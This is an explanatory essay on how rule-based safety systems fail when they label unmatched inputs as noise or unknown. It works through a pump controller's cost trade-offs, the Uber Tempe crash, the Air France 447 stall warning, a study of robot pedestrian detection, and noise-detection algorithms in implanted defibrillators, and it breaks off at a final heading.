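If the controller ignores an unmatched input, it loses M with probability p, so the expected cost is p × M. If it reacts, it loses F whenever there was no hazard, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Ignoring is therefore the cheaper policy when

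p × M < (1 − p) × F

Ignoring an unmatched input is right when M/F < (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability that the input signals a hazard, M is the harm from missing a hazard, and F is the harm from a false reaction. At p = 0.01, ignoring the input is right as long as a missed hazard is less than 99 times as harmful as a false reaction.

Suppose a needless stop costs the plant $500 in lost production, a set of ruined bearings costs $20,000, and 10 of every 1,000 unmatched readings come from a real hazard. Over 1,000 such readings, ignoring them all would cost 10 × $20,000 = $200,000, while stopping the pump every time would waste 990 × $500 = $495,000, so the controller should ignore them. If a failed bearing would also flood the building and bring the damage to $100,000, ignoring them would cost $1 million, and the controller should stop the pump. The two policies cost the same when a missed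 hazard costs $49,500.

Even if most unmatched inputs are disturbances, it therefore doesn't follow that the controller should ignore them. At p = 0.4, most would still be disturbances, but ignoring them would be right only if a missed hazard cost less than $750, which is 1.5 times the cost of a false stop.

### Are most unmatched inputs disturbances?

Engineers have good reason to suspect a disturbance or a fault first. Gavin writes that the first explanation for a sudden increase in anomalous data is almost always a faulty sensor. The NASA team started from the same assumption and then tested it.

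An engineer who wants to rely on p = 0.01 needs someone to investigate about 300 independent unmatched events and find every one harmless. If the true share of hazards were 1%, the chance of finding none among 300 events would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so that result would make the engineer reasonably confident that p is below 1%. A year of log entries reading "noise" doesn't count towards the 300, because the controller assigns that label without anyone investigating the event.

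The share of hazards among unmatched inputs, p, can also be much larger than their share among all inputs, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose 20 of 10,000 readings are hazards, or 0.2%. If the rules match 9,950 readings, including ten of the hazards, the other ten are among the 50 unmatched readings, and p is 20%. A learner that drops rules for rare failures, as RIPPER can, leaves more hazards unmatched.

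Even an accurate measurement of p applies only to the conditions under which it was made. The true value can rise when the plant changes its fluid, and the measurement means little if an attacker chooses the inputs.

### Do disturbances pass?

The second premise, that disturbances pass, holds for knocks but not for loose cables. It also implies that a reading that persists is less likely to be a disturbance, but the pump's controller never tests for this. Suppose that 1% of unmatched episodes are hazards, that every hazard lasts longer than a minute, and that only one disturbance in 1,000 does. Then 100,000 episodes include 1,000 hazards and 99,000 disturbances, and 99 of the disturbances last longer than a minute. Hazards therefore make up 1,000 of the 1,099 episodes that last longer than a minute, or 91%.

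By the inequality, ignoring the shaking after the first minute is right only if a missed hazard costs less than about a tenth as much as a false stop, which here means under $50. Labelling the same reading as noise was reasonable when the shaking began but is unreasonable a minute later. A timer would let the controller account for this, though it would still miss a failing bearing that shakes the pump in short bursts.

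Events also differ in duration, so the estimate of p depends on whether one counts episodes or readings. If 99 knocks produce one reading each and one bearing failure produces 10,000, the failure is 1% of the episodes but 99% of the readings. An engineer who estimates p from episodes but applies it to each reading separately will keep ignoring the failure for as long as it lasts.

### Is reacting costly?

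The case for labelling unmatched inputs as noise is strongest when a false reaction costs more than the hazard. If the pump supplies cooling water to a furnace, a needless stop could wreck the furnace, while ignoring a real hazard would ruin only a set of bearings. Suppose the needless stop would cost $200,000 and the bearings $20,000. Ignoring unmatched readings would then cost less on average unless more than 91% of them were hazards. An engineer might therefore choose the noise label even while expecting it to be wrong fairly often.

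The cost of a false reaction depends on the reaction, though, and the premise tends to be based on a drastic one. If the controller could ask a mechanic to look at the pump for a few minutes, a false reaction might cost $20 instead of $500. At p = 0.01, ignoring the reading would then be right only if a missed hazard cost less than 99 × $20 = $1,980. The bearings cost ten times that, so a plant may be able to afford an inspection for every unmatched reading even if it can't afford to stop for each one.

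Cheap reactions become less useful when there are too many. At p = 0.01, the mechanic would make 99 wasted trips for each useful one, and after a few months might stop going or go without looking properly. The $20 would then buy no protection. A timer would help here too, by sparing the mechanic nearly all of the knocks.

### Does anyone review the ignored inputs?

Reviewing the log reduces the cost of a missed hazard, because the damage stops when somebody notices it. If a shaking pump does $1,000 of damage a day, a review after a week limits the loss to $7,000. With p = 0.01 and false stops at $500, ignoring unmatched inputs is cheaper only while a missed hazard costs less than $49,500, so somebody has to review the log at least every 49 days. If the damage were $10,000 a day, somebody would have to review it within five days.

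Although the ozone team reviewed its flagged data, it took 14 months from the October 1983 readings to reach a firm conclusion, mostly because of a processing backlog and the wait for a reliable second measurement. A review that slow would come too late to prevent a pump failure.

A noise label also makes review less likely. It implies that the log entry contains nothing to act on, so a busy mechanic has good reason to skip it. NASA's flag marked a reading as one the program couldn't handle, which at least gave people a reason to ask why.

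In the same interview, Farman said that somebody at NASA had forgotten to add a short message stating how much data the program had set aside that month. Bhartia and McPeters reply that data managers at NASA usually track such anomalies. Farman's complaint still suggests a simple remedy, an automatic count, which would not depend on anyone's habits. For the pump, the count would be enough to reveal the new fluid without anyone reading the log entries. If the controller logs one reading a second, constant shaking produces 86,400 noise labels a day, compared with a handful from a few knocks.

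## Silent misclassification: wrong labels that raise no alarm

The pump's controller labelled real shaking as a disturbance, kept the motor running because of that label, and gave nobody a reason to look. This is a silent misclassification, which has three conditions:

1. The label is wrong.
2. A later stage acts on the label as if it were right.
3. Nothing reports a problem.

Cases that meet only two of these conditions are less serious. If the controller labels the shaking as noise and keeps the pump running, but a separate vibration alarm rings, the label is wrong and the motor depends on it, but a mechanic can stop the pump. If the plant is still testing the controller and hasn't connected it to the motor, the same wrong label raises no alarm but doesn't affect the pump. In a third case, the controller correctly labels a knock as noise, keeps the pump running and reports nothing.

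An engineer can test a working system for each condition separately. Checking the label requires independent evidence, such as a mechanic's inspection or a second sensor. To find out whether anything depends on the label, the engineer can change it by hand and see whether the machine behaves differently. To test the reporting, they can feed in a reading the controller is certain to mislabel and wait for a message. A log entry counts as a report only if somebody reads it in time to change the outcome.

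### When "unknown" is silent too

Even when an "unknown" label is true, a later stage has to turn it into something definite before it can act. If that stage treats the unknown object as absent, it replaces the true label with a false one that may meet all three conditions.

The test therefore has to follow the label through to the motor or the brakes, because a classifier can flag every input it doesn't recognise without the planner changing what it does.

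### Why a high accuracy hides it

Accuracy is the share of cases that a controller gets right. Suppose an engineer tests the pump's controller on 10,000 episodes, 100 of which involve the shaking caused by the new fluid.

| Situation | Episodes | Right action | Controller's action | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary running | 9,700 | run | run | 9,700 |
| Overheating | 200 | stop | stop | 200 |
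| Shaking from the new fluid | 100 | stop | run | 0 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | | | **9,900** |

The controller is 99% accurate and misses every case of the new hazard. A second controller that stopped the pump in all 100 shaking episodes, and needlessly in 150 ordinary ones, would get 9,850 of the 10,000 episodes right, or 98.5%. If each needless stop costs $500 and each missed hazard $20,000, as before, the first controller's mistakes cost $2 million and the second's cost $75,000.

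Reporting the score for each row (100%, 100% and 0%) reveals the problem only if the table has a row for the hazard. An engineer who collected the test episodes before the plant changed its fluid would have only the first two rows, and the controller would score 100%. It would also score 100% if the engineer took the right answers from the controller's own log, because the log records all 100 shaking episodes as noise.

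### The labels in the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, explains what the system did in the seconds before the crash.

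The car is only an analogy for a rule-based controller. Its labels came from software that combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The steps after labelling were closer to rule-following, because each label had a set consequence.

The system could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It then gave most objects a goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane with the traffic. An object labelled "other" got no goal. The system treated it as stationary, and counted it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

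The system also assigned no explicit goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but it could still predict their path from their observed speed, as long as it kept the label "pedestrian" throughout. It never gave Herzberg that label. The NTSB attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, since the design did not account for people crossing elsewhere.

The system also used an object's earlier positions to predict where it would go, but discarded them whenever the label changed. Suppose a person is 6 metres to the side of a car's path and walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second. A second later the distance is 4.6 metres. From those two positions, a program can calculate that the person will reach the path in a little over three seconds. If the label changes between the two measurements and the program drops the first, it can't calculate from the second alone whether the person is moving.

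The NTSB reconstructed this sequence from the car's data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other | static |
| 4.2 | vehicle | static |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | static |
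| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

Nearly every time the label changed, the system went back to predicting that the object would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for the system to predict movement, it predicted movement along the next lane. Neither prediction fitted a person walking across the road, so the car kept to about 45 mph. It had slowed slightly by the end, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

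At 1.5 seconds, the system planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 seconds, it had determined that the object was fully in its lane and that the manoeuvre was no longer possible. It did not classify the situation as an emergency until then.

The sequence meets all three conditions. The label "vehicle" was wrong, and "bicycle" was half right but came with the wrong goal. "Other" was true, but the planner treated the object as "static", which was false. The car kept driving according to these predictions. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and first sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

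A system that labels an object a vehicle, then unknown, then a bicycle within three seconds has failed to identify it, and a simple count of label changes would have revealed the failure. Uber's system instead discarded evidence each time the label changed.

### Whether the car needed the right label

In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Driscoll (2019) questioned why developers of automated vehicles care so much about identifying objects. Driscoll suggested that, for now, a car only needs to distinguish things it must not hit from things light enough to hit safely, such as a plastic bag. Under that scheme, it would not have mattered whether the system labelled Herzberg a vehicle or a bicycle.

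Using two classes still leaves hard cases. Driscoll doubts that automated cars will soon be able to tell a thick streak of blown snow from a hard-packed drift. The car would also have to predict movement, since a person beside the road is a hazard only if they are about to step into it. But it could do so from an object's positions without knowing what the object was. Peter Ladkin, whose message Driscoll was answering, similarly argued that because the software restarted its prediction at each new label, it could not apply the obvious rule that an object on a collision course is dangerous whatever it is.

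Uber's later changes support this view. Its revised software kept an object's earlier positions even when the object's label changed, which protects against a wrong label without correcting it. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, using its September 2018 software, the car identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That software included several other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the positions would have achieved alone.

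### The second without braking

When Uber's system detected an emergency, it held back any planned braking for one second, a delay Uber called "action suppression". During that second, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because the system sometimes detected hazards that didn't exist and would otherwise have made violent manoeuvres to avoid them.

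This is another form of the noise default. The engineers made the system wait because they expected most sudden emergencies to be false, just as the pump's engineer expected most odd readings to be knocks.

The worry about false alarms was reasonable. Ladkin pointed out that a car that often brakes hard for no visible reason will tend to get hit from behind. Uber's test cars had been in 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car, though the NTSB doesn't attribute those to false braking. After the Tempe crash, Uber removed the delay and reported no increase in false alarms, but it had made other changes at the same time and was testing at no more than 25 mph.

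At the end of that second, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if doing so could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to soften an impact. In Tempe, it was too late to avoid the collision, so the car began to plan a gentle slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact.

A rough calculation separates the effect of the delay from that of the labels. The system could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by up to 5 m/s² each second, so a car travelling at 45 mph would stop in about 42 metres. According to the NTSB, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the collision. It was about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before the collision.

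With a correct prediction at 3.9 seconds, the car could therefore have stopped with ordinary braking, but by the time it recognised the emergency, it no longer could. If it had started braking then, without the delay and within the same limits, it would still have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the system built up its braking so slowly. After the crash, Uber raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up, from 5 to 20, which on the same calculation reduces the speed at impact to about 23 mph.

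### The other causes of the crash

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the operator's failure to watch the road because of her phone, rather than the labels, as the probable cause. Her account had been streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before, so she was looking away for almost exactly the period in which the car was predicting the wrong path.

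The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When police repeated the approach four nights later, an officer in the driving seat could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

The car's original braking system could also have helped. Volvo had built the car to detect pedestrians and brake automatically, but this system switched off whenever Uber's was driving. The companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between commands from both. Ladkin thought it made sense to run only one of two duplicate safety systems, because engineers would otherwise have to analyse every way the two might interact.

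Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result, but the margin is large.

The NTSB also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators, Arizona's lax oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs. According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, Uber originally put two operators in each car but cut this to one in October 2017.

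Because of how it labelled Herzberg, the car did nothing for 4.4 seconds, from first detecting her to recognising the emergency. The only safeguard Uber had left in place was an operator whose job was to notice when the software was wrong. IEEE Spectrum reported that the car alerted the operator when action suppression began, but the NTSB states that it gave no alert at that point. The operator would have had to notice by herself that the car was not slowing down.

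### The stall warning on Air France 447

The Tempe planner treated an unknown object as harmless. On Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board, a warning system did something similar with an "invalid" reading. The system could only warn the pilots, not control the aircraft, but its logic was strictly rule-based.

A wing stalls, losing much of its lift, when its angle to the oncoming air (the angle of attack) is too steep. The Airbus A330 has three sensors for this angle, and in the mode the aircraft was in, a voice calls "stall, stall" when the highest valid reading passes a threshold. According to the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by the BEA, France's air accident investigation authority, the warning can't sound if all three airspeed measurements are below 60 knots, because the computers then treat the angle readings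 as invalid.

The exception exists because the angle sensors need enough airflow to work properly and could set off false warnings without it. An aircraft rolling slowly along a taxiway, for example, is in no danger of stalling, whatever its sensors show.

The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, after ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the pilot flying pulled the nose up. The stall warning began at 2:10:51 and sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither pilot mentioned it. By then the aircraft had stalled so deeply that the measured airspeeds fell below 60 knots, which made the angle-of-attack readings invalid. The warning therefore stopped, within a few seconds of the captain's return from a rest break.

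For the rest of the flight, the warning sounded when the aircraft was slightly closer to recovering and stopped when it was further away. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the airspeed readings rose, the angle readings became valid again and the warning restarted. At least twice, the pilot seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up, and the warning stopped. No valid angle reading in this period was below 35 degrees.

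"Invalid" may have been a fair label for the readings, since the sensors were working outside the conditions their designers had planned for. The harm came from the next step, because the pilots heard no stall warning whether a reading was invalid or safe.

This gap in the warning did not cause the stall, because the crew had already ignored the warning for nearly a minute. The BEA thinks the stopping and starting may have made it much harder for the captain to understand the situation, but that it was probably already too late to recover.

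A related fault came earlier and may have mattered more. Just after the autopilot disconnected, the warning sounded twice, for less than a second each time. The second should have lasted about two seconds longer, and a third should have followed. The threshold for the warning depends on the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound, and the blocked probes probably made that speed appear far too low. The threshold then rose to about 10 degrees, well above the actual angle, and the warning stopped. An exception that prevents false warnings helps crews trust real ones, but here bad data cut real warnings so short that they resembled false ones. The BEA lists these brief warnings among the possible reasons the crew didn't believe the long one.

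The BEA suggested that in some conditions it might be better for the stall warning to work all the time. According to the aviation magazine Flying, the report recommended a review of how the warning works at very low airspeeds.

### Robots that proceed when they see nobody

The two accidents show how silent misclassification happens but not how often. Taiwo and Ekechi (2026), in *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking*, measured its frequency for a simple decision. A robot with a single camera estimates where people are and stops if anyone is too close. Otherwise it proceeds, even when it has no estimate of a person's position.

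They used public videos of real pedestrians, filmed from above, in which human annotators had marked where each person was. They then placed simulated robots, each 60 centimetres across, on a grid over the walkable area. A moment counted as dangerous if somebody was less than half a metre from a robot's edge. A neural network detected people in the video, and other software estimated their positions on the ground and tracked them before the final step, which was the only one that used a rule.

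Taiwo and Ekechi tested the full system on two scenes, called Zara01 and Hotel. With the most accurate of their three methods for estimating positions, the robots proceeded in 56.7% of the dangerous moments in Zara01 and 77.5% of those in Hotel. They also divided these misses by cause:

| | Zara01 | Hotel |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate of the person's position | 33.0% | 64.2% |
| Wrong estimate of the person's position | 23.7% | 13.3% |
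| **All missed dangers** | **56.7%** | **77.5%** |

Missing estimates caused more than half of the misses in Zara01 and more than four-fifths in Hotel. The network detected only 43% of the annotated people in one scene and 26% in the other.

These rates don't predict how real robots would perform. The cameras filmed the pedestrians from a height, where the network performed poorly, and Taiwo and Ekechi had not retrained it for that view. Their robots also stood still. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because it used the annotations to match each detection to the right person, which a real robot would have to do itself.

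The robot gets the same result when the network fails to detect someone as when the floor is empty, whereas the pump's controller can detect when no rule matches. Taiwo and Ekechi could count the missing estimates only because people had annotated the videos. If the fallback action were changed so that a missing estimate meant "stop", the robot would hardly ever move, because it would stop whenever it detected nobody. At best, it could act more cautiously when a person it had been tracking disappeared from view.

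Taiwo and Ekechi also tested a more cautious rule that uses only a person's sideways distance from the robot, not how far ahead or behind they are. Sideways distance is never greater than the full distance, so with accurate positions this rule can't miss a danger. But it stops the robot for somebody 6 metres ahead and only slightly to one side. With the camera's estimates, it reduced missed dangers to 38.8% in Zara01 and 70.6% in Hotel. The time robots spent stopped with nobody near rose from 1.1% in both to 20.6% in Zara01 and 14.6% in Hotel.

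Even the cautious rule missed most of the dangers in Hotel. It can compensate for a poor estimate of distance but not for a missing person. Poor detection also reduced false alarms, because a person the network misses can't cause an unnecessary stop. Judging the robots by their false alarms would therefore have made poor detection look like an improvement.

Accuracy would have been just as misleading. The counts that Taiwo and Ekechi give for Zara01 imply these figures:

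| Decision rule | Dangers missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 100% | 98.1% |
| Full distance, estimated from the camera | 56.7% | 98.4% |
| Sideways distance, estimated from the camera | 38.8% | 93.6% |
| Sideways distance, from annotated positions | 0% | 91.7% |

Only about 2% of moments were dangerous, so a robot that never stopped for anyone would be right 98.1% of the time. The system that missed more than half the dangers has the highest accuracy in the table, and the one that missed none has the lowest. Taiwo and Ekechi recommend publishing the rates of missed dangers and unnecessary stops separately, along with the share of misses that came from missing estimates. They also recommend running the decision rule on true positions to show how many mistakes come from the rule itself.

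## Noise labels in implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, works almost entirely by rules, whereas the Tempe car and the robots used learned software to find people and applied rules only afterwards. Doctors place the device under the skin of the chest and run an insulated wire, called a lead, into the heart. The ICD times heartbeats and gives an electric shock if they are dangerously fast.

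The most urgent rhythm to detect is ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. Without a shock, the person usually dies within minutes. A needless shock can also kill by starting fibrillation in a heart that was beating normally. Some ICDs therefore have a noise label and withhold the shock when a fast signal seems to come from a damaged lead.

### The detection rules

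An ICD measures the interval between one beat and the next, which is 300 milliseconds at 200 beats per minute. Doctors divide the possible heart rates into zones and program a rule for each. Brignoli, Mattera and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world use of a novel ventricular tachyarrhythmia detection algorithm*, give the settings for a 77-year-old man with heart failure:

| Beats per minute | Intervals needed | Action |
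|---|---|---|
| Below 141 | none | none |
| 141 to 171 | 50 | record only |
| 171 to 200 | 25 | treat |
| Above 200 | 12 | treat |

Fibrillation at 240 beats per minute would produce 12 intervals in three seconds. A longer count gives a brief burst time to end by itself but delays the shock.

The man's device came from Abbott, which now owns the former St. Jude Medical range. These devices compare each interval with the average of that interval and the three before it. If the interval is fast and the average is slow, or the reverse, the device does not count the interval. After five counted slow intervals in a row, it labels the rhythm normal and ends the episode, even if it was preparing a shock.

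### Shocks caused by a broken lead

A lead bends with every heartbeat, and after some years its conductor or insulation may fail. The damage can produce rapid electrical signals that the ICD counts as beats. The fault is similar to the pump's loose cable, but the false reaction is much more dangerous. Welte's 2017 Bordeaux medical thesis, *Diminution des thérapies inappropriées en lien avec les ruptures de sonde*, cites research in which up to 61% of patients with a failed lead received needless shocks.

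*When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!* (Fontoura, Silvestrini et al., 2021) describes a 19-year-old man who came to an emergency department after his ICD shocked him eight times in one day. It had given him no shocks in the previous five years. Noise in the lead caused one unnecessary shock, and a later burst of noise caused two more, which set off real fibrillation. The device needed another four shocks to stop it. He survived, and doctors gave him a new lead.

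### How SecureSense compares two channels

St. Jude Medical designed the SecureSense algorithm to prevent such shocks. In May 2012, US regulators approved a range of devices containing it, according to Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology (2012).

The algorithm compares two channels. The near-field channel, which the ICD normally uses to count beats, measures the voltage between two electrodes close together near the tip of the lead. The far-field channel measures the voltage between a coil on the lead and the device's metal case, so it covers much more of the heart. A real heartbeat should appear on both channels, but noise from a break in the near-field circuit should appear only on the near-field channel.

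Welte gives the rule in full:

1. When two out of three near-field intervals are fast, the device opens a noise counter.
2. Each fast near-field interval adds one to the counter.
3. Two fast intervals on the far-field channel reset it to zero.
4. When the ordinary detection count is full, the device checks the noise counter. If it is below 10, treatment can go ahead. If it is 10 or more, the device labels the signal as lead noise, withholds treatment and transmits an alert.
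5. The device checks the noise counter again just before giving a shock. After a shock, SecureSense stays off until the episode ends.

If fibrillation at 240 beats per minute appears on both channels, the far-field channel keeps resetting the noise counter, so the device delivers the shock. If a broken lead produces the same near-field signal while the heart beats 70 times per minute, the far-field intervals are about 860 milliseconds, so nothing resets the counter and the device withholds the shock.

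Unlike the pump's default, SecureSense's rule is specific to noise and supported by evidence. But a disagreement between two channels shows only that one of them is wrong, and the rule assumes it is the near-field channel.

### How well it works

Beau, Greer and colleagues (2016), in *Performance of an ICD algorithm to detect lead noise*, tested SecureSense on recordings from patients. They recorded noise that they produced by handling the device or its leads, and real arrhythmias that doctors had induced to test the shock. They then played the recordings through a bench-top device running the algorithm.

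The noise-detection algorithm withheld treatment in 231 of 238 recordings of sustained noise (97.1%) that the device would otherwise have diagnosed as a dangerous rhythm. It correctly labelled 47 of 52 shorter bursts of noise. It also identified all 853 real arrhythmias, with no meaningful delay.

Even with no failures in 853 recordings, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.35%, by the same reasoning as for the pump's 300 events. Doctors had also induced these arrhythmias under controlled conditions, and an arrhythmia that develops in a failing heart may give a weaker signal.

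Welte, Strik and colleagues studied SecureSense in 486 patients at three French centres (*Multicenter investigation of an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator algorithm to detect oversensing*, 2017). The algorithm withheld 22 needless treatments in three patients. One patient had a faulty lead. In the other two, the device counted the electrical signal from the heart's upper chambers as an extra beat, which made the heart rate seem far too high.

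The devices of 57 patients issued alerts for bursts of apparent noise too short to trigger treatment. In 19 of these patients, the cause was a failing lead that needed replacing. Such an alert gives doctors a chance to replace the lead before it causes a shock.

SecureSense made mistakes in both directions. Of 336 episodes that the devices had classified as ventricular arrhythmias, 15 were actually caused by signals from the upper chambers or by electrical surgical instruments. Two of the 393 short bursts labelled as noise were real tachycardias, or abnormally fast rhythms, which the far-field channel had missed. Both ended on their own, so the wrong label did no harm.

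### A noise label that expired

Devices from Medtronic, another manufacturer, also compare two channels, but their noise label expires after 45 seconds by default. The company chose this limit because about 88% of noise episodes are shorter. *Turning a blind eye to the far field* (Tuohy, Ryan and Galvin, 2016) describes a man who died less than two hours after his lead began to produce noise.

His ICD at first labelled the signal as noise and withheld treatment. A conflict with another algorithm ended the noise label after 8 seconds. Medtronic had by then corrected this fault in a software update, but the correction would probably not have saved him, because the noise lasted more than 15 minutes and the label would have expired anyway. The third shock started real fibrillation, and three more shocks failed to stop it.

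A timer would have helped the pump, but noise from a broken lead can last as long as the lead stays broken. Here the device labelled the noise correctly, but its reaction when the timer ran out was fatal. Doctors can switch off Medtronic's time limit. SecureSense has no time limit by default, which might have saved this man, but it also means a wrong noise label can last indefinitely.

### Five patients whose treatment SecureSense withheld

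Koneru, Swerdlow and colleagues (2017), in *Mechanisms of Undersensing by a Noise Detection Algorithm That Utilizes Far-Field Electrograms*, report five patients who did not get needed treatment for a ventricular arrhythmia because of the SecureSense algorithm. They attribute the failures to limitations in the algorithm's design and programming. The central problem is undersensing, a channel's failure to register real beats.

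The rule can fail if the far-field channel misses every second beat. In one of Welte's examples, a far-field interval counts as fast if it is shorter than 400 milliseconds. Fibrillation at 240 beats per minute has intervals of 250 milliseconds, but the channel would record intervals of 500 milliseconds, and none would count as fast. The noise counter would then not reset, so the device would label the fibrillation as noise.

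A channel can miss beats because the signal's strength varies during fibrillation. After each beat, the device raises its threshold to 62.5% of that beat's height and then gradually lowers it, so it may miss a weak beat that comes soon after a strong one. A small timing difference between the two circuits can also make the channels disagree. In five of the short bursts in the French study, this difference made an interval count as fast on one channel and slow on the other.

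SecureSense transmits an alert when it applies a noise label, so a wrong label is not completely silent. But the alert reports a lead problem, and a doctor is unlikely to read it in time. *Novel ventricular tachyarrhythmia detection enhancement detects undertreated life-threatening arrhythmias* (Wilkoff, Sterns and colleagues, 2021) cites survival of 46% when patients receive a shock within 7 minutes and 13% when it takes more than 12.

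### Passive mode

SecureSense includes a safeguard against undersensing, and the devices in the French study already had it. The safeguard checks for three signs that the far-field channel is unreliable: two registered beats weaker than 0.6 millivolts, fewer than two registered beats, or an interval longer than 2.2 seconds. If any of these occurs, the algorithm switches to passive mode, in which it still detects noise but no longer withholds treatment.

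This changes the fallback action when the evidence for noise is poor. However, it would not help in the example above if the beats the far-field channel did register were strong. Those beats would be 500 milliseconds apart, none of the three signs would appear, and the device would still withhold the shock.

Passive mode can also switch on when it shouldn't. *Inappropriate disabling of an ICD noise-detection algorithm in pacemaker-dependent patients* (Welte, Gang and colleagues, 2019) reports this in people whose hearts rely on the device's pacing. A likely explanation is that the device mistakes noise for heartbeats and stops pacing, so the heart pauses and the long far-field interval looks like undersensing. SecureSense therefore fails to protect these patients from shocks caused by sustained noise.

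*Recurrent implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shocks due to automatic deactivation* (Seiler, Schaarschmidt and colleagues, 2022) describes a 46-year-old woman who came to hospital after several shocks, having ignored an earlier vibration alert from her ICD. Staff placed a communication wand over the device to read its data, which put SecureSense into passive mode by default. The device then gave her four shocks while her heart was beating normally, even though it had correctly identified lead noise.

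Seiler and colleagues say that the manufacturer's description of the algorithm did not mention this behaviour. They recommend holding a magnet over the device, which suspends the shocks, while reading it. The woman was so afraid of further shocks that she had the ICD removed.

### Ten patients whose fibrillation went untreated

ICDs can also fail to treat fibrillation that they have not labelled as noise. *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues, 2017) describes ten patients whose devices were working normally but did not treat fibrillation in time. Five died, four needed external shocks, and one survived because the ICD eventually gave a shock. SecureSense was on in three of the devices, but the paper does not name it as a cause in any of them.

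In nine patients, the fibrillation did not meet the criteria doctors had programmed. When no rule applies, the defibrillator gives no treatment by default.

One 62-year-old patient's defibrillator treated only rates above 200 beats per minute, and only when 30 of the last 40 intervals were that fast. His tachycardia settled at about 182 to 207 beats per minute, so it kept crossing the threshold but never produced enough fast intervals to trigger treatment. The device stored short episodes for 46 minutes as the rhythm deteriorated into fibrillation, but never treated him. A threshold of 182 would have led to treatment.

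A 66-year-old man's ICD detected fibrillation and began to charge. It then missed several weak beats, counted five slow intervals in a row, labelled the rhythm normal and cancelled the shock. The fifth interval lasted 332 milliseconds, and the device's limit for a fast interval was 315. If doctors had set the limit at 333, as in the manufacturer's clinical trial, that interval would not have counted as slow and the device would have given the shock. Paramedics restarted his heart, but he died of brain damage.

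Another of the nine was closer to a wrong match. The device missed beats, so it measured the fibrillation as slower than it was and placed it in a zone where it also tested for regularity. An irregular rhythm in that zone usually comes from the upper chambers and doesn't need a shock, so the device withheld one.

The doctors had good reasons for high thresholds. Clinical trials had found that higher thresholds and longer counts reduced needless shocks, and none of the 6,414 patients given such settings died of untreated fibrillation. In 2015, an expert consensus statement recommended thresholds of 185 to 200 beats per minute for most patients, whatever the make of device. Seven of the nine patients had settings that were consistent with this advice but that no published trial had tested on their manufacturer's devices.

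Each manufacturer counts intervals differently. Boston Scientific's devices can detect fibrillation even if 40% of the intervals are slow, while Medtronic's allow 25%, so the same threshold can leave a wider gap in one device than in another. Doctors tested eight of the devices at implantation, and all eight detected fibrillation reliably with the settings that later failed.

### Why these cases give no rates

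Neither set of cases shows how often ICDs fail. Koneru and colleagues selected patients because SecureSense had withheld needed treatment, and there is no matching count of everyone who had the algorithm switched on. It would also be wrong to compare their five patients with the 22 needless treatments that SecureSense prevented in France, because the two figures come from different groups.

Thøgersen and colleagues reviewed every death among ICD patients at two of their hospitals. Failure to detect fibrillation accounted for five of the 47 deaths, or 11%. This is a share of deaths, so it doesn't measure the risk to a living patient.

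*When ICDs Do Not Deliver*, a review by Christopher Monkhouse and colleagues, shows how much the rate of missed shocks depends on which patients are counted. A check of 849 patients at Barts Heart Centre in London found no undetected arrhythmias over an average of 20 months. The clinic kept the same settings for its more than 4,000 ICD patients, and later learned that six had died without a needed shock. Those six were about 0.15% of the clinic's ICD patients, but 29% of the 21 patients whose devices the team examined after death.

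The true rate is hard to find because hospitals rarely examine ICDs after a death. Monkhouse and colleagues point out that most studies of detection algorithms use recordings from survivors, which leaves out the fatal mistakes. Even an examination may find nothing, because a device may not store an episode it never detected.

### VF Therapy Assurance

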